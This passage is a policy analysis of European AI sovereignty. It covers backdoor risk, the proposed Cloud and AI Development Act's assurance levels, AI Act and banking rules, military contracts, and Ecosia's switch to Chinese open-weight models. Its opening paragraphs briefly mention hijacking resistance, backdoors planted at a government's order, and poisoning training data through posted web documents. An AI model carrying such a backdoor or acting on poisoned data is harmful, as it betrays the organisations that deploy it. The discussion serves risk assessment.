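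European models have no obvious advantage in resisting attacks. CAISI compared DeepSeek and GLM with American and other Chinese models, so its figures do not show how well Large 4 resists hijacking. Training a model to resist hijacking is slow and expensive, and the larger American laboratories can afford more of it. GLM-5.2 might be safer as an office agent than a European model that nobody has tested as thoroughly.

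The clearest security benefit of a European model is a lower risk of backdoors. Beijing cannot order Mistral to plant one, and a French court could punish Mistral if it did. European inspectors could also ask to see the training data and interview the engineers, which they cannot do at Moonshot. Outsiders could still try to create a backdoor by posting documents online that a European developer would collect as training data, and a dishonest employee could do more. Amazon's Ergo also avoids Chinese control, but its customers must trust an American company and the US government.

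This gain matters most to organisations, such as power grid operators, that need an agent with wide permissions in a network where sabotage could be catastrophic. They may reasonably accept a weaker model from a developer they can inspect. A company that uses a model to sort invoices on an isolated server has less reason to do so, because a backdoor there could do little more than misfile invoices.

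## What governments, banks and armies will accept

An institution may refuse to buy a model that does well in every test if it can't hold the developer responsible for errors. When a hospital's AI system leaves a drug allergy out of a discharge letter, somebody has to compensate the patient, explain the error to an inspector and prevent the next one. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights without a warranty, and a Belgian court could do little to make either company pay. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will treat software, including AI, as a product. A European company that sells a product built on Moonshot's Kimi will then have to compensate people it injures, even if the fault lies in the weights, and will have little hope of recovering the money from Moonshot.

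A European hosting company can fill part of this gap. It can sign a contract under German law, accept liability for failures and let auditors into its data centre. But it can't tell a client what text Moonshot used for training, and if a court asks why the model gave a certain answer, the host can explain little more than the client can.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle, because a model on an isolated server can't send documents anywhere, whoever trained it. Reputation may matter more. The Berlin search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones in October, and *Ecosia lâche Mistral pour des IA chinoises* (Onizuka, 2026) described the move as a blow to European sovereignty. A private company can tolerate such coverage, but a defence minister would have to answer for it in parliament.

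### Four levels of cloud service

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not deal with sovereignty. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) would do so for cloud services. The Commission proposed it on 3 June, nine days before the American order against Anthropic. According to the proposal, European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and three foreign companies now hold over 70%.

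CADA sorts cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". These apply to the company that runs a service, whereas the four degrees of sovereignty used so far apply to the model. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) give the criteria, and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) summarises the criteria for the top level.

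| Level | Main conditions | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has an EU establishment, keeps its servers and customer data in the EU, and assesses itself | Yes, unless its home country makes companies report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them |
| 2 | Staff are also in the EU, and an independent auditor checks the service | Yes, if it shows that its home government cannot read the data, interrupt the service or impose sanctions through it |
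| 3 | Staff are EU citizens | No, unless the Commission has recognised its home country as an "associated third country" |
| 4 | The provider holds a stricter security certificate, and no foreign party controls the development of its software | No |

Every public body would need at least level 1. Work that matters to public order, from electricity supply to policing and defence, would need level 2, 3 or 4. Each government would decide which level applies to which activity, and the Commission could overrule it. The Irish law firm William Fry expects about a fifth of public-sector workloads to need level 2, and reports that the Commission's working assumption for level 4 is about 1% (*EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, reprinted by Mondaq).

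Most workloads would therefore probably stay at level 1, where an American company with European servers can certify itself. That helps explain why Irion and Warso, in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), expect CADA to preserve the status quo.

CADA isn't law yet. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as in progress on 18 November and reported that several European groups supported it, while others, mostly foreign, complained that it was discriminatory. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament wanted it to give Europe more control over essential technologies. CADA would apply one year after it entered into force, and public bodies would then have up to 12 months to leave an unsuitable service. If it entered into force in mid-2027, some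 ministries could keep such a service until mid-2029.

### Chinese weights on a European host

CADA's ownership limits apply to the company that runs the service and to its subcontractors. Microsoft could not offer Mistral's Large 4 at level 3 unless the Commission recognised the United States, but a French host might be able to offer Kimi at that level. DeepSeek's own service would fail even level 1, because China has required companies since 2021 to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours. A ministry that downloads Kimi onto its own servers is not buying a cloud service, so the levels would not apply to it.

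At levels 2 and 3, a French host must still block any remote access in foreign software, have the source code of the parts that matter for security audited, and keep a plan for replacing them. The blocking and the plan are easy for a self-hosted model, but the audit is difficult because no auditor can read weights line by line.

It is also unclear whether weights count as software. CADA borrows its definition of software from an earlier EU law, which refers to computer code. If weights don't meet that definition, a European host could perhaps run Kimi even at level 4. Otherwise, level 4 would probably exclude Kimi, Amazon's Ergo and every other foreign model, leaving that work to European developers such as Mistral. A host could argue that Moonshot no longer controls a copy it has released, but Moonshot did control the model's design. Parliament could settle the question with one sentence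 in the text.

The licence may matter as well. Under CADA, a subcontractor is any company that has a direct contract with the provider and contributes to the service. A large host needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell Kimi K3. An auditor might decide that this agreement makes Moonshot a subcontractor, which would rule out levels 2 and 3. DeepSeek's licence would avoid this problem.

European developers would have to pass an ownership test too. From level 2 upwards, auditors would ask for a list of all direct and indirect shareholders, according to ComplexDiscovery, an American publication on legal technology. Samsung led Mistral's latest funding round, though a minority stake alone does not give control. If Canada's Cohere ends up controlling its joint company with Aleph Alpha, that company could reach level 3 only if the Commission recognised Canada, and could not reach level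 4.

*Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy*, a response from the European cloud trade association CISPE, describes a different weakness, a loophole that would let a European reseller hold the contract and pass on a foreign-controlled company's service at levels 2 to 4. CISPE's members would gain from closing the loophole, but if it is real, the law would reserve even less work for Europeans than its text suggests.

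### Would armies lose the best AI?

In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz argues that CADA's biggest flaw is probably that it gives up the best AI for defence and intelligence, where Europe needs it most. At level 3, an army could rent the strongest American models only if the Commission recognised the United States as an associated country, a status that has six conditions.

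Among other things, the country must have an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, keep its own cloud market open to European companies and have no power to make a provider interrupt its service. It must also have no measures that "impede the provision of state-of-the-art technologies". Barczentewicz notes that, read literally, this excludes any country with export controls, including an ally whose controls protect the chip alliance that EU members have agreed to join. According to William Fry, American companies would also struggle because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from them wherever they store it.

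Barczentewicz reads the conditions correctly, but they are meant to prevent interruptions like the June order. His objection is therefore strongest for tasks where an army gains a lot from a better model and can manage without it for a few weeks, such as searching its own software for flaws.

Under CADA's exceptions, a public body may buy an unrecognised service if no "adequate or reasonable alternative" exists, if a similar tender within the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Barczentewicz expects these exceptions to be hard to use and says that a buyer may first have to run a tender that fails, but under the Commission's text any one of the three circumstances is enough. The buyer must justify the purchase as exceptional and show that it didn't deliberately write the tender too narrowly. While European models trail by most of a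 year, an army would have a fair case for buying the best available model to find software flaws, but not to help with translation.

*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a brief from the American law and economics centre ICLE, argues that the top levels confuse sovereignty with insulation from foreign law, owners and suppliers, and that Europe can't realistically get that insulation for the AI it most needs. The Commission has accepted this for chips by leaving hardware out of CADA's criteria.

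### What the AI Act means for a company that uses a Chinese model

The AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, the maker of a new model has had to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The maker of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. DeepSeek's R1 was trained with roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but newer models may well be above it.

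Makers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence may skip the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define open source strictly, and a licence that requires some businesses to get separate permission probably does not qualify. DeepSeek's MIT licence would qualify, but those of Kimi K3 and Large 4 probably would not.

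These duties stay with the maker, so a European insurer that downloads Kimi breaks no rule if Moonshot neglects them. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the maker of a new model if it retrains an existing one with more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, although a European team that kept training Kimi for years might reach that threshold. A company could also inherit the maker's duties if it built a product on a model whose developer had clearly excluded the EU, as MiniMax did in its licence for H3.

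A company that relies on Chinese weights also faces regulatory risk from Brussels. The Commission can fine a model maker that breaks the rules and, in serious cases, order it to withdraw the model from the EU market. A European host would then find it hard to keep selling access. 虎嗅网 also asks whether Brussels will keep Chinese models out of critical industries if US-China tension grows.

### What banks must be able to show

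Banks and insurers have had to follow the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act since January 2025. They must examine technology suppliers before signing a contract, and contracts for important services must let them and their supervisors inspect the supplier. They also need a tested plan for leaving a supplier. So Cornelißen's advice to keep a replacement model ready is close to a legal duty for a bank that runs an important service on Claude.

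A bank that rents Kimi from a European host can get these terms from the host, but they won't bind Moonshot. If the bank runs the weights itself, it has no supplier to inspect, and it has to show its supervisor that it has tested the model and can replace it. Using the model to decide who gets a loan is harder still. The AI Act classes such systems as high-risk, and their makers will have to document how they built and tested them. With Kimi, the bank would be unable to provide some of that documentation.

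Two large banks have chosen Mistral. BNP Paribas signed an agreement in July 2024 that covers Mistral's current and future commercial models, and HSBC signed one in December 2025 to run the models on its own systems. BNP made its choice before DeepSeek became famous, so it was probably comparing Mistral mainly with American companies. Both banks wanted a developer they could hold to a contract, and HSBC also wanted to control the machines the models run on. A downloaded Chinese model would give a bank that control, but not a developer it could hold to a contract.

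CADA may eventually affect banks as well. The Commission expects regulated companies to copy the requirements that governments set for themselves, and CADA would let the Commission order risk assessments for private companies in critical sectors.

### Army contracts and government bans

The French armed forces have made the clearest military commitment. In January 2026 their ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, access to Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. The French and German governments had announced plans two months earlier to work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration.

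Governments have been quick to bar DeepSeek, but mostly as a hosted service. Australia removed it from government devices in February 2025. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration in July 2025, after a warning from its cybersecurity agency. The warning exempted open models run locally without any contact with DeepSeek's servers, a distinction the technical evidence supports. The American procurement ban this autumn may also cover models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

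A ban on the service still affects how officials see the weights. A Czech civil servant may run DeepSeek locally, but has to explain the exception to colleagues who remember only the ban, and would not have to do so for a contract with Mistral.

### Why Ecosia left Mistral

Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects, says it has 20 million users. In May 2026 it replaced OpenAI with Mistral because it wanted greener and more private AI, with nearly all of it coming from a European provider, according to Fi Projekt's *Ecosia i Mistral AI se udružili* (2026). It dropped Mistral in October, as heise online's *Adieu Mistral* (2026) and TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026) confirm. TechNode names Qwen, GLM and Kimi among the replacements.

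Christian Kroll, Ecosia's founder and chief executive, explained the decision in a Politico interview, relayed by 杨 (2026) in *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型*. Kroll was disappointed with the quality of Mistral's model, which he said was a full year behind its competitors, and complained of overloaded servers. He also disliked France's reliance on nuclear power, a complaint that Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, found bold from a German company, given Germany's energy mix. Nor did he consider Mistral truly sovereign, because it depends on international investors.

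Ecosia left Mistral over its foreign investors, then chose models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. It now buys its AI from Melious, a European platform, so it can still tell users that a European provider serves them. Ecosia evidently cared more about who runs the model than about who trained it, and most about quality.

Kroll says the change halved Ecosia's costs and improved performance. 송 (2026), in *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장*, treats the saving as his claim, and nobody else seems to have published figures. The saving is plausible, but other clients might not match it. Mistral's Large 4, presented two days before the news broke, costs slightly less per token than GLM-5.3. Ecosia says it uses small models, so much of the saving may come from choosing a cheaper model for simple questions. That choice is easier when several developers offer good small models and one host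 sells them all.

### Do clients trust a European product built on Chinese weights?

Ecosia announced its choice, but there are no figures yet on whether users left because of it. Its users also risk little, since the AI features are optional.

Other European companies have used Chinese weights in products that depend on trust. The Swiss company Proton, which sells encrypted email, launched an assistant called Lumo in July 2025 and named the open models behind it. One of them, a coding model from the American company OpenHands, was based on a Qwen model. Most of Lumo's users probably never noticed the Chinese origin. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing made the origin part of its sales pitch in November 2025, when it released a compressed version of R1 and said it had removed the censorship.

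These companies kept control of the servers or changed the weights, and they disclosed what they had used. A supplier that called its product European and left clients to discover Qwen inside would fare much worse, especially with a ministry. Under CADA, the model would also be hard to hide from auditors, because a provider at level 2 or above must give them a complete list of its software components, including third-party ones. An audited European host that discloses its use of a Chinese model may therefore satisfy many public clients, but a client that wants to question the people who trained the model will still need a European developer.

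### How much demand is reserved for a European developer?

The law would reserve very little of this spending for European developers. Suppose Europeans pay Anthropic and OpenAI about €23 billion a year, as guessed earlier, and public bodies account for a fifth of that, or €4.6 billion. If spending is divided among the levels in the same proportions as the Commission's estimate of workloads, level 4 would be worth about €46 million a year. Only European developers could compete for it, provided that weights count as software. Level 2 would be worth about €900 million, but American companies could compete for it with the right safeguards. At level 3 the provider would normally have to be European, but it could run Chinese or American weights.

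Secret work probably costs more per workload than ordinary office work, because the supplier has to adapt the model and install it on isolated networks. If level 4 were worth ten times as much, it would bring in €460 million, which is nearly the €500 million a year that the small public team would cost and about a sixth of the cost of a €3 billion laboratory.

CADA would also give European suppliers a small advantage in ordinary tenders for innovative cloud services and AI. Buyers would have to award points for European added value, which can include models developed in the EU, but the Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120 and says these points must not decide the contract. Suppose a bid based on Large 4 gets all 15, and one based on Kimi gets 5 because it runs on European servers. If price counts for 40 points and the Kimi bid costs half as much, it gets 40 for price and the Large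 4 bid gets 20, which puts the Kimi bid 10 points ahead before quality is scored.

Voluntary preference is worth far more than either rule. If Mistral meets its revenue target for this year, its European sales will come to about €750 million, or 16 times the estimate for level 4. Some of those clients want a European developer, while others may like the product or the help that comes with it. Ecosia was in the first group in May but left in October, so the preference has limits. If regulated private companies copied the government's rules and reserved 5% of the remaining €18 billion for European models, that would add about €900 million. All of this revenue could support a modest-sized laboratory, but one that spends €3 billion a year would still depend on investors or subsidies.

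Where foreign models are excluded, a European model can meet much of the demand even if some foreign models are better. A ministry that wants summaries of secret reports could use Mistral's Large 4, or perhaps Soofi S for simpler documents. The EU consortium led by Domyn could add another option. Mistral would then have to share a small market with publicly funded models.

虎嗅网 thinks the AI market is splitting in two. In its view, anyone can supply AI for translation and customer service, as with water and electricity, but a country has to own the AI it uses for cyber defence and military planning, as with weapons. Armies do not follow that rule strictly even for weapons. Several European air forces fly the American F-35 because they think no European jet does the same job, and accept the dependence that comes with it. A defence ministry could likewise use a European model for its secret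 paperwork and still ask for an exception when its security team needs the best American one.
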